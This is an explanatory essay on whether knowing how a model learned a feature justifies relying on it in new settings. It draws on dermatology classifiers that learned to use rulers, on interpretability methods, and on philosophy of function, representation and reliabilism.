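# Does knowing how a model learned a feature justify relying on it in new settings?

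## What it means to know a feature's origin and to rely on the feature

Engineers choose the training procedure and examples for a modern AI model, but the model learns the rules it follows by adjusting to those examples. A feature is a property or pattern that the trained model represents internally and may use in producing outputs, such as the presence of a tumour in a photograph or the language of a sentence. A feature's origin is the training data, objective, rewards and sequence of changes that caused the model to have it. Researchers can increasingly trace features to their origins. Whether a well-documented origin is a reason to rely on a feature in settings where nobody has tested it depends on what exactly people know about the origin and what they want to use the feature for.

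Suppose a hospital trains an image model on photographs of skin, each labelled with a biopsy result. Researchers find a feature in the trained model that becomes active on nearly every photograph of a tumour and on hardly any other. They then notice that most of the tumour photographs in the training data also show a ruler, while few photographs of harmless moles do, because the hospital's doctors measure the lesions that worry them. A doctor at a clinic in another town wants to use the model and must decide what to conclude from this history.

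The doctor can't tell from the training history alone whether the feature detects tumours, rulers or a blend of the two, because all three fit the training photographs well. If it detects rulers, the model will miss tumours at a clinic that has no rulers and raise false alarms at a clinic that puts one beside every mole. But knowing the history lets the doctor run a test that might not have occurred to anyone otherwise, which is to photograph the same mole with and without a ruler and see whether the feature's activation changes.

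This case is close to a real one. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who helped build a well-known skin cancer classifier, explained in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that the algorithm was more likely to call an image cancerous if it contained a ruler, because the images with rulers in its dataset were more often malignant. Networks can learn to exploit even a weak link, as they did in a study of another collection of skin images, *Interpretations are useful* (2019). The paper gives a very rough count of images containing some sort of measuring tool, at 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones.

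Commercial models can have this fault too. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a melanoma classifier that was already on the market by digitally adding scale bars to images of 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles. Without the bars, the classifier correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. With four of the six bar designs, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%. The experiment revealed the fault by altering only the test images, without tracing anything to a training set, which counts against the claim that knowing a feature's origin is indispensable.

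### How training produces features

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. The calculations use adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The measure of error is called the training objective. It does not specify which patterns the network should use to reduce the error. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Any pattern that helps to lower the error tends to grow stronger, whether it is a tumour or a ruler.

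For each input, a network's layers produce intermediate numbers called activations. One can picture the activations at a given layer as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is often a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is active.

Developers usually train a model in stages. They pretrain it on a huge general collection of text or images, then fine-tune it on a smaller set chosen for a particular job. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examined a skin-condition classifier that was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then fine-tuned on images of skin. A tumour feature in such a model may have developed from one that first helped distinguish dog breeds, so its origin can span both stages.

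Reinforcement learning, which is common in the later training of chatbots, doesn't require example answers for the model to copy. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the model generates the examples itself, much of a feature's origin lies in the scoring rule.

### Finding a feature and testing it

Individual neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many candidate features and rebuilds the activations from the few that are active at once. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of a medical model that handles images and text, uses an autoencoder with about 16,000 candidates, of which about 77 are active for each token (a small unit of the model's input).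 A researcher then names a candidate after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

(The catalogue is a little arbitrary. Autoencoders that start from different random numbers can learn different features, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out in arguing that the field should study training as well as finished models.)

In the tumour case, the first mistake occurs when the researchers name the feature. If their sample of images comes from the same hospital, the images that activate the feature most will show tumours and rulers together, and researchers looking for tumours will name it "tumour". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish two meanings of "feature": the vehicle, which is the component inside the model, and the content, which is the outside condition that the component represents.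 The doctor can know the vehicle in exact numerical detail and still be wrong about the content.

Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that autoencoders can produce convincing-looking features, and says researchers must show that these features actually mediate behaviour. One way is steering, in which researchers add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes. If adding the direction raises the model's tumour score, the feature plausibly plays a part in the diagnosis. But steering tests only how the feature affects the output, not what in the photograph activates it. A feature that responds to rulers would therefore pass as easily as one that responds to tumours, provided it drives the diagnosis. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change the photograph itself, for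 example by removing the ruler.

### Novel settings and underspecification

The training distribution is the range and frequencies of inputs in the model's training data. A novel setting, which researchers also call "out of distribution," is one where the inputs differ systematically from that distribution. For example, a clinic that uses different cameras or no rulers is a novel setting, while a new patient at the hospital that supplied the training data is a new input but hardly a novel setting.

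Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training. If *P* is the training distribution and *R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*) is the average error of a model *f* on inputs drawn from *P*, the held-back examples estimate only *R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*). D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about equally low *R*<sub>P</sub>. If those models disagree on some other distribution *P*′, the hospital's test scores cannot help it choose among them. Which one the hospital gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

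D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a case in which the misleading cue improves accuracy in training, such as the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctor's judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks, so the ink adds to what the skin shows, and the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. The hospital's rulers could well work in the same way. If so, the training objective favours using the ruler, and training again with a new seed should reproduce the fault. The history of the data is useful here in a way that test scores are not, because finding out why the doctors used a ruler helps to show which of these problems the clinic faces.

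### Four kinds of knowledge about an origin

People who say they know where a feature came from can mean different things, but often they mean that they know which data contributed to it. For the tumour feature, this would be a list of training photographs with an estimate of how much each contributed. Biderman and colleagues note that such estimates answer two questions that researchers commonly confuse: how much an example would contribute if one reshuffled the data and trained again, and how much it contributed to one particular finished model. The doctor, who is about to use a particular finished model, needs an answer to the second question.

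The data include the labels, which reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) describes annotators whose marking of signs such as redness varied with skin tone, even among images of the same disease. A model trained on their annotations reproduced the pattern on unseen images, though nobody had given it the skin type. Finding no problem in a list of suspected artefacts can also mislead. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) examined seven in skin images, including rulers and ink, and found no strong correlation for any single one. It concluded that the actual sources of bias are most probably hard to find.

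Another way to know a feature's origin is to know which objective or reward favoured it. In the hospital example, the objective was to match the biopsy result, so training could favour any cue that predicted it. Objectives also affect a model's internals in ways that its outputs do not reveal. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines 61 models that researchers trained to have known quirks. The training objective substantially changed how easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk, even when the models displayed it equally strongly.

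Researchers also study when a feature formed by comparing checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows language models through pretraining and reports that features develop from detectors for particular tokens into more abstract grammatical ones, even after accuracy has levelled off. Timing can be evidence of what a feature does. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, argues in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that if a structure is responsible for some function, one might expect the two to arise together. If the hospital's feature appeared just as the model began to recognise the few tumours photographed without a ruler, that would be evidence that the feature detects tumours rather than rulers.

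Finally, we may know what the developers intended. This is usually the easiest thing to find out, but it is a poor guide to what the model learned, because developers' intentions affect the weights only through the data and objective they choose. The hospital would have wanted a tumour detector whether or not the photographs contained rulers, so knowing its intention doesn't tell us whether the model relies on them.

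### Two ways of relying on a feature

The doctor may rely on the feature without seeing it, by reading a diagnosis that the feature and many other components produce. How the components work together then matters more than what is known about any one of them. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found a neuron for measurement scale bars in a melanoma classifier, along with others for blue plasters and reddened skin. Based on such findings, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. The model remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. A red tint, for example, still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining, with artefacts pasted at random onto the training images, greatly reduced the sensitivity. Presumably other parts of the network carried the same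 information.

People may also read the feature directly, as a monitor. The clinic's software could display the feature's activity beside each photograph, and researchers hope to monitor language models for signs of deception in a similar way. For this use, the feature must still track its content in the new setting, but the model need not use the feature for anything. The origin of the tool that reads the feature, such as an autoencoder, also matters, because that tool was trained on a particular set of activations.

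The same feature can suit one job and not the other. Suppose the doctor runs the test and finds that the feature tracks rulers. It is then a bad basis for a diagnosis but may be a very good warning, because the software can flag every photograph that activates it and request another without the ruler.

### Four strengths of the claim

The claim that knowing a feature's origin justifies relying on it in a new setting has at least four versions, which require very different amounts of support.

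1. Origin knowledge is sufficient for trust. Whoever knows that a feature has a sound origin may rely on it in the novel setting without testing it there.
2. Origin knowledge is necessary for trust. Without it nobody is entitled to rely on the feature in a novel setting, however well the feature does in tests.
3. Origin knowledge is some evidence for trust. A sound origin makes it more probable that the feature will hold up, by an amount that may be large or small.
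4. Origin knowledge is mainly a way to discover reasons for distrust. Its value lies in exposing rulers, and a history without rulers earns the feature little credit.

It already seems doubtful that knowing a feature's origin is enough to justify relying on it in a new setting. Even if the hospital had cropped every ruler out of its photographs, the new clinic would still have its own cameras and mix of skin tones.

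Saphra comes close to the claim of necessity in telling Quanta Magazine that without a grasp of a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". That is a statement about understanding, though, and it takes a further premise to get from there to trust. A clinic that has checked the model against biopsies for a thousand of its own patients seems to have a reason to rely on it, whatever it knows about the training. (A defender of necessity can reply that by then the setting is no longer so novel.)

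Knowledge of a feature's origin can be treated as some evidence for trusting the feature, or mainly as a reason to distrust it. The two views differ on how much it can add to trust. If finding a ruler in the training photographs should lower the doctor's confidence, then a search that could have found one but didn't must raise it at least slightly. The size of that increase depends on how many faults the search would have missed.

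## Whether a feature's history settles what it is for

The doctor might use a feature's history to find faults and also to learn what the feature is for, and so whether its response to a ruler beside a harmless mole is a mistake. Someone who studies only the finished skin model can record what activates the feature and how the feature changes the diagnosis. Many philosophers of biology think this kind of record could never settle what a part of an organism is for, because the part's purpose depends on how it came to be there. Some philosophers now hold the same view of features in trained models.

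### The case against studying only finished models

In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra argued that a model's history matters. Saphra uses the title to describe methods that look at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. The essay opens with an old European belief that birds felt honoured to host a cuckoo's egg, since they fed the cuckoo chick more eagerly than their own. The feeding is consistent with this belief, and it would have been hard to recognise that the host was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's role evolved.

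Saphra complains that researchers find a tidy pattern in a trained network, such as a neuron that responds to one kind of word, and assume that the network relies on it. Biology suggests other explanations. The human tailbone has lost its original function, and a network may likewise contain a vestigial circuit that helped early in training but no longer visibly affects how the network handles familiar inputs. Some traits depend on earlier ones, as a complex eye could develop only in animals that already sensed light. Traits can also compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and loses sharpness of vision. Some things are side effects, like the junk DNA that makes up most of our genetic code but doesn't influence our bodies.

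A ruler feature in the skin model might be left over from early training, when rulers were the easiest cue to learn, and do nothing now. The tumour feature might have developed from it. Or the model might have learned to use rulers so well that it never learned much about skin, which would be the worst of these possibilities for a clinic without rulers.

Researchers usually try to find out what a feature is for by intervening on the network, for example by steering. Saphra doubts that this is enough. An intervention may capture only some kinds of behaviour and miss interactions between features. It also puts the network in a state unlike those it had in training. The network may then behave erratically, and researchers can mistake this for a finding.

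Saphra and coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the finished models formed clusters that handled new inputs differently. They suspected that training runs were getting stuck in separate basins, regions of possible weights that training does not easily leave. But the finished models were equally consistent with one cluster containing slower runs that would eventually join the other. The team settled the question in favour of basins by examining checkpoints, copies of the models saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, though some other models did move to the better cluster.

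The essay concedes that watching a model train does not establish what causes what, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. It also concedes that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. Saphra writes that even ancient people could see what many organs were for, since "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The joke about brains shows that a purpose that seems obvious can be wrong. Saphra makes the modest recommendation that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints instead of only the last.

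In this essay, history is evidence about what a feature does. Philosophers who hold an etiological theory of function go further and claim that a part has its function because of its history.

### Function as the effect that selection kept

A healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Etiological theories explain the difference by the heart's causal history: pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, and thumping does not. Larry Wright developed an early version in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out as two conditions. The function of X is Z if and only if

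1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Wright's conditions are too broad. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip conducts the current and continues because it does so. The conditions would therefore make conducting electricity the function of the grip. To avoid this, later theorists require a process of selection. For Karen Neander, an organ's function is what organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the animal's ancestors and led natural selection to favour the genes behind them. Other versions count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. Justin Garson counts it as selection when some items persist while others disappear, as happens with connections in the brain, even if nothing is copied. This makes the theory easier to apply to a neural network,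 since training usually adjusts a single model and does not breed a population.

Learning can also give something a function. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) counts an output as a "stabilized function" of a system if producing it has helped such systems to evolve, has led the system to learn to produce it, or has helped an organism to survive. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, making the parent smile is a function of the clapping, even if clapping did not evolve for that purpose.

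Teleosemantics uses such functions to explain what a state inside a brain or machine represents. Its great attraction is that it allows a state to be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the difficulty of accounting for such mistakes, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state that usually responds to dogs also responds to a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever activates it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and was right about the horse. But if its function is to indicate dogs, it was wrong about the horse because it failed to perform that function, as a heart can fail to pump.

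### From evolution to training

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply this theory to language models. Traits that improve fitness tend to persist, and so do arrangements of weights that reduce training error. They argue that what an arrangement is for depends on how it helped reduce that error. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves the weights towards lower error, but they think this makes no difference, because either process provides a goal and, with it, a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

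For the hospital's tumour feature, the argument would go like this:

1. Early in training, activity along some direction happens to be slightly stronger for malignant lesions than for harmless ones.
2. Some of this activity raises the model's cancer score, which reduces the error on photographs with a malignant biopsy.
3. Training therefore strengthens the weights that produce the activity and the weights that pass it on to the score.
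4. The finished model has the feature because the activity went together with malignancy, so indicating malignancy is the feature's function.
5. If the feature becomes active at the new clinic for a harmless mole beside a ruler, it misrepresents the mole.

The same steps could have produced a feature that responded only to rulers, and they would leave open whether that feature was for detecting tumours or rulers.

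The philosopher Fred Dretske found the same difficulty in ocean bacteria that die in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so downwards into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held above the bacteria will draw them up into oxygen, which kills them. Their internal magnets have malfunctioned if they are for indicating where there is no oxygen, but if they are for indicating magnetic north, they have worked perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky.

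Theorists disagree about such cases. For Ruth Millikan, a state represents the condition under which the behaviour it prompts succeeds. A raised cancer score succeeds when the lesion is malignant, so even a feature that responds only to rulers would represent malignancy, and would misrepresent the mole. For Neander, a state represents what reliably triggers it. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, so it represents those things rather than flies. By that reasoning, the hospital's feature would represent rulers, and the fault would lie in the rest of the model, which treats them as a sign of cancer. Even with complete knowledge of the training, the doctor would have to choose between these theories to know what the feature is for.

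Philosophers disagree about language models in much the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model that has to predict the words of a physics textbook would benefit from tracking some physics, so training for prediction could select for features that track the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière take a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), though they put more emphasis on fine-tuning with human preferences and think pretraining has this effect only in limited domains. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) also starts from selection history, but concludes that features in a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs.

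What a feature is for matters when what people say about the world is false. Suppose a feature is active for safe medicines, and also becomes active for a drug that everyone wrongly thinks is safe. If the feature is for tracking safety, this is an error. If it is for tracking beliefs about safety, it is working correctly, but a patient who relies on it will still be harmed.

### What a feature should do and what it will do

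Even if everyone agreed that the skin feature is for detecting tumours, the doctor would not know whether it will detect them at the new clinic. A function sets a standard that things often fail to meet. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, though that is what they are for. Functions were introduced to account for the possibility of error, so we can't infer that a feature will perform its function just because it has one.

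An explanation of why a feature helped in the past also depends on the conditions at the time. Millikan calls an account of how a trait helped in the cases that mattered for selection a "Normal explanation", capitalised because Normal cases may be rare. When a honeybee's dance sends other bees towards nectar, the Normal explanation includes the nectar and assumes background conditions such as constant gravity. An explanation of how the skin feature reduced the training error would include tumours and assume the hospital's cameras, lighting and doctors' use of rulers. The new clinic may differ in these respects, and if it does, the explanation doesn't apply there.

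Dretske gives the example of a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, so a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels will ring them too. The bell's function is still to announce visitors, but its ring is no longer good evidence that a person is there.

Shea's account of useful correlations makes this more precise. Let *F* mean that the feature is active and *G* that the lesion is malignant. Activity carries exploitable information about malignancy within a region if *P*(*G* | *F*) > *P*(*G*) throughout that region "for a univocal reason", meaning a single reason. The correlation may also be negative. The region can be a place and time or any other collection of cases.

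Shea imagines a person who falls ill after eating meat of a particular shade of green, a sign of a harmful bacterium, and then avoids leaves of that colour. In leaves, the colour is a sign of a plant toxin, so the person is right to avoid them, but only by accident. Likewise, if the skin feature correlates with malignancy only because of how the hospital's doctors use rulers, the correlation holds at the new clinic for the same reason only if doctors there use rulers the same way.

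The history can identify the reason for the correlation, but the doctor has to look at the clinic to find out whether that reason holds there. (Whether good performance in training gives some reason for trust without such a check is a question for theories of justification such as reliabilism, which ties justification to the reliability of the process behind a belief.)

### Functions without a history

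Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to whichever activity of the whole system we want to explain. Researchers could discover these "role functions" from the finished model alone, by altering a feature and watching how the diagnosis changes. But on this account, a part that can't perform a role doesn't have that function, so it can't malfunction. Some defenders reply that biology doesn't need the concept of malfunction. Others define abnormal functioning as statistically atypical. That would be an odd standard for software, because if a company sends the same skin model to a thousand clinics, every copy can make the same mistake and none will be atypical.

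*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to keep the idea of malfunction without relying on training history. It starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. A system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

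The philosopher Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers can't intend anything for components they know nothing about. The conference paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they did intend the concrete to withstand the sea. The paper argues that this intention was enough to give the minerals the function of forming those structures.

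The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit people's reasons for studying models. Researchers say what a feature represents to predict failures and make models more useful, and the paper calls these concerns "largely ahistorical". This seems right about the doctor, who wants to diagnose patients and has no interest in what the hospital's training rewarded. If the clinic later uses the same feature only to flag photographs that contain rulers, detecting rulers becomes its function without any retraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who do appeal to selection, allow in a later blog post that the best theory for artificial networks may differ substantially from the best one for living things.

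### Two models with identical weights

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would walk and talk like the original. But it would have no evolutionary history and would never have learned anything, so a theory that bases representation on history implies that its brain represents nothing. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject such theories.

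A model is a file of numbers, so its duplicate is easier to imagine. Suppose a photographic archive trains a model to pick out pictures containing a measuring tool, and by an enormous coincidence the model ends up with exactly the same weights as the hospital's skin model. (In practice, different training histories usually leave internal differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that most of its pairs of networks with different early training came to behave alike after the same later training, but still differed internally.) Given a photograph of a harmless mole beside a ruler, the two models have identical activations and produce the same output.

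On Millikan's version of the etiological theory, the hospital's model has made a mistake and the archive's model has performed its function, though no test could distinguish the two files. Role functions are the same in both models as long as we are explaining the same activity. Deployment functions depend on who is using the files and for what. If the clinic uses both for diagnosis, both have made a mistake, but if it uses one to sort pictures, that model has not made a mistake. A third copy, written by a random number generator, would have no etiological function, but it would have the same role functions as the others and would acquire a deployment function once somebody used it.

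The objection to history is now easy to state. Let *w* be a model's weights, *x* an input, *y* an output and *h* the model's history. For any history,

*P*(*y* | *w*, *x*, *h*) = *P*(*y* | *w*, *x*).

If we know a model's weights and input, knowing how it learned a feature doesn't help us predict its output. Why should that history determine what the feature is for?

Millikan replies that humans are a historical kind, united by descent, so what we know about humans would apply to Swampman only by accident. Shea is unconvinced, because Swampman would fall off a cliff just as we would, and it is unclear why generalisations about representation should depend on descent when those about gravity don't. David Papineau replies that our ways of explaining behaviour are suited to a world without swamp creatures. But identical models with different uses are less far-fetched than swamp creatures, because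 anyone can copy a model's file and use the copy for something else.

Shea himself replies that we use representations to explain success and failure, and that without a history there is no success or failure to explain. He imagines two swamp systems, one that reliably catches passing objects and one that reliably reaches slightly to the side, so that objects bounce off its hand. If current dispositions were all that mattered, missing would count as success for the second system, and a chance alteration that made the first system miss would give it a new goal rather than damage it. We want to say that a guided missile that always lands a kilometre north of its target is going wrong, but its current dispositions don't justify that judgement.

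Shea adds that a swamp creature would soon acquire functions by learning. This would not apply to a model whose weights stay fixed after training. But Shea also accepts deliberate design as a source of functions, and allows that someone could give a glow-worm a function by using it as a switch to turn on the heating at dusk. For artefacts, this makes Shea's view fairly close to one based on deployment functions.

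Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, defends the appeal to history by arguing against theories that do without it. Those theories have to appeal to what a system is disposed to do, under either actual or standard conditions. If actual conditions count, a system loses representations too easily, because a blindfold would stop a visual system from correcting its states and so deprive them of content. If only standard conditions count, something has to determine which conditions are standard. Hundertmark argues that the plausible candidate is design or past selection, so these theories would depend on history too.

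Hundertmark criticizes theories about minds, but a similar problem arises for deployment functions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution". At a clinic where the skin feature tracks only rulers, it may contribute nothing to diagnosis, and then it is hard to see what contribution is characteristic of it. Citing what it contributed in earlier tests or at other clinics would also appeal to its history, though a history of use rather than training. The users' intentions set a standard for the whole model but give much less guidance about a component that none of the users has heard of.

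So a feature's history may well be needed to say that a *component* has gone wrong. The doctor doesn't need to know that, because a missed tumour is a failure of the diagnosis whatever the feature was for. The doctor needs to predict how the feature will respond to the clinic's photographs, and that depends only on the weights and the photographs. The training history still helps, because nobody can work out from millions of weights how a network will respond to every new picture, and knowing what it learned from narrows the possibilities. But it helps only as evidence about the weights. If the doctor knew that the two files were identical, the archive's records would be as good a guide to the hospital's model as the hospital's own records.

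## Whether a sound origin gives reason to trust a feature beyond training

If a feature's history matters to the doctor only as evidence about the weights, the doctor needs to know how good that evidence is. Suppose the hospital's records look sound. The labels came from biopsies, and training rewarded the model for telling malignant lesions from harmless ones. Someone who trusts the tumour feature for this reason is arguing roughly as follows:

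1. The process that produced this feature rewarded tracking tumours.
2. Processes that reward tracking something produce features that track it.
3. So this feature will track tumours at the new clinic.

The argument fails because premise 2 doesn't specify the conditions under which the features track what they are supposed to track. The premise is often true of training conditions, but that implies nothing about the clinic. The conclusion would follow if the premise held everywhere, but it doesn't.

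Dragonflies show that a feature with a sound origin can fail in a new setting. They use polarised light to find water, and presumably evolution favoured this because it worked. But Smart, James and colleagues (2020) point out in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that oil polarises light far more than water does, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck.

The limited reading of premise 2 has a precise counterpart in statistics, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain. Let *A* be the model's true accuracy on the training distribution and *Â* its success rate on *N* randomly chosen examples that the developers held back. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

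*P*(|*Â* − *A*| ≥ *δ*) ≤ 2*e*<sup>−2*Nδ*²</sup>.

With 10,000 test photographs, the chance that the two figures differ by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. But this bound holds only for photographs drawn from the training distribution.

Watching the model learn and stopping at the right moment may not help either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports experiments in which the label was correlated with the source of the data during training, much as tumours are with rulers at the hospital. The researchers then tested the networks on data where that link had changed, though each label and each source was as common as before. Accuracy on the worst-handled group was high from early in training when the test data kept the original link, but rose slowly or even fell as training went on when the link had changed. The gap remained even when the researchers picked the best checkpoint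 using the new data.

### Reliable processes

Process reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, seems to base justification mainly on a belief's origin. It holds that a belief is justified if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls this a historical theory. If Arthur has good evidence for something but believes it only because he hopes it is true, his belief isn't justified, because the evidence played no part in producing it.

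Reliabilism applies here to the doctor's belief that a particular lesion is malignant, not to the feature. The doctor forms this belief by photographing the lesion, running the model and reading the result. Training built the model earlier and is not part of that process. Similarly, a thermometer from a careless factory may still be accurate, and if it is, reading it is a reliable way to learn the temperature. So reliabilism requires that the feature work at the clinic, and its training history is at most evidence that it will.

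Reliabilism also doesn't require the doctor to understand the model. Smart and colleagues give the example of an expert bird-watcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher but can't say exactly how. They think people who rely on machine learning implicitly view it the same way, and they add that we have to restrict the domains in which we count a model as reliable.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) develops these ideas into "computational reliabilism". On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and they establish its reliability through indicators that don't require tracing its inner workings. Some indicators are technical, such as validation against clinical data. Others concern scientific practice, such as whether experts in the field helped build the algorithm, or how a community tests and debates the results. Durán includes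 protocols for collecting and curating data, so a well-documented origin could count as an indicator, though no indicator guarantees reliability by itself.

Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original labels were correlated with something in the photographs. Training had rewarded the network for tracking the label, and the network had learned to do so. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing on this basis that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no access to.

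Durán also allows that an algorithm may be only "locally reliable". IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States (though reports suggest IBM exaggerated it). In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to local clinicians' best judgement. Grote and colleagues worry that computational reliabilism presupposes much of what it should provide, since expert trust and a history of successful use are most informative where standards for using a model are already settled. The more basic problem for the doctor is that the model has no history of use at the new clinic.

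### How broadly to describe the process

Anyone who appeals to reliable processes has to say which process they mean. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman press this objection against Goldman in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process he used could be described as perception, as vision, or as visual experience of a maple on a sunny afternoon. These processes may differ in how often they lead to true beliefs, and choosing one seems arbitrary.

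The same problem arises with the hospital's classifier, since someone who says that its feature "came from a reliable process" could be describing the training in any of three ways. The engineers trained an image classifier on biopsy results, and perhaps most such classifiers contain good tumour features. The photographs they used also usually showed rulers alongside tumours, and training on photographs like that may have a much worse record. Finally, they trained this particular model with this particular random seed, which happened once and either produced a tumour feature or didn't.

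One reply is to leave out of the description anything that had no causal role. Smith may have been wearing green socks, but they didn't affect what he saw. The rulers may have affected what the model learned, so they may belong in the description of its training. Knowing a feature's origin helps here because it can rule out descriptions of the training that are too favorable.

Measured reliability depends on which inputs are counted. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal to count only inputs that are sufficiently similar to the one at hand. This can account for a model that works well in one hospital and badly elsewhere, but the doctor would have to know which similarities matter. If the hospital's photographs of moles include rulers, a photograph without one is similar in the relevant way only if the model ignores rulers.

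### Whether the diagnosis could easily have been wrong

Many philosophers think that knowledge requires more than a reliable process. If a clock stopped at 8:14 and you happen to look at it at 8:14, you will be right about the time but won't know what time it is. One explanation is that your belief isn't safe, meaning that it could easily have been false. If you had looked a minute later, you would still have believed it was 8:14.

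Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that we should trust a model only if its users can know that its outputs are correct, and that such knowledge requires the outputs to be safe, meaning they could not easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that is accurate except that it mistakes SARS for Covid. Its diagnoses may be safe where SARS is very rare. At a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis. The detector and its origin are the same in both places, so a sound origin can't be enough for safety.

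If the skin feature responds to rulers and the new clinic puts a ruler beside every mole, a correct tumour diagnosis there is also unsafe, because the next patient could have had a harmless mole and received the same result.

A suspicious-looking mechanism can also be safe. Vandenburgh describes a small model that is meant to output *x*, given two inputs, *x* and *y*, that are each 0 or 1. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. Suppose *x* stands for a tumour and *y* for a ruler. When there is a tumour, the ruler changes *z* from 1 to 1.3, so someone examining the model would correctly find that the ruler has an effect on *z*. But the ruler never changes the output. So even if the doctor learns that photographs containing rulers helped shape a feature, the diagnoses may still be safe.

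Safety doesn't avoid the generality problem, because someone has to decide which situations are close enough to count. Timothy Williamson, who defends a safety condition, acknowledges this in a passage that *Complexly Based Beliefs* quotes. Safety still suggests a practical test, which is to vary whatever could easily vary at the clinic and see whether the diagnosis stays correct.

### Arguing from origins

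A critic might object that any appeal to a feature's origin commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim solely by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives an example. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry brought this up when Western countries considered similar bans. The philosopher Maarten Boudry explains that this argument fails because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, which we would have discovered even if the Nazis had never existed.

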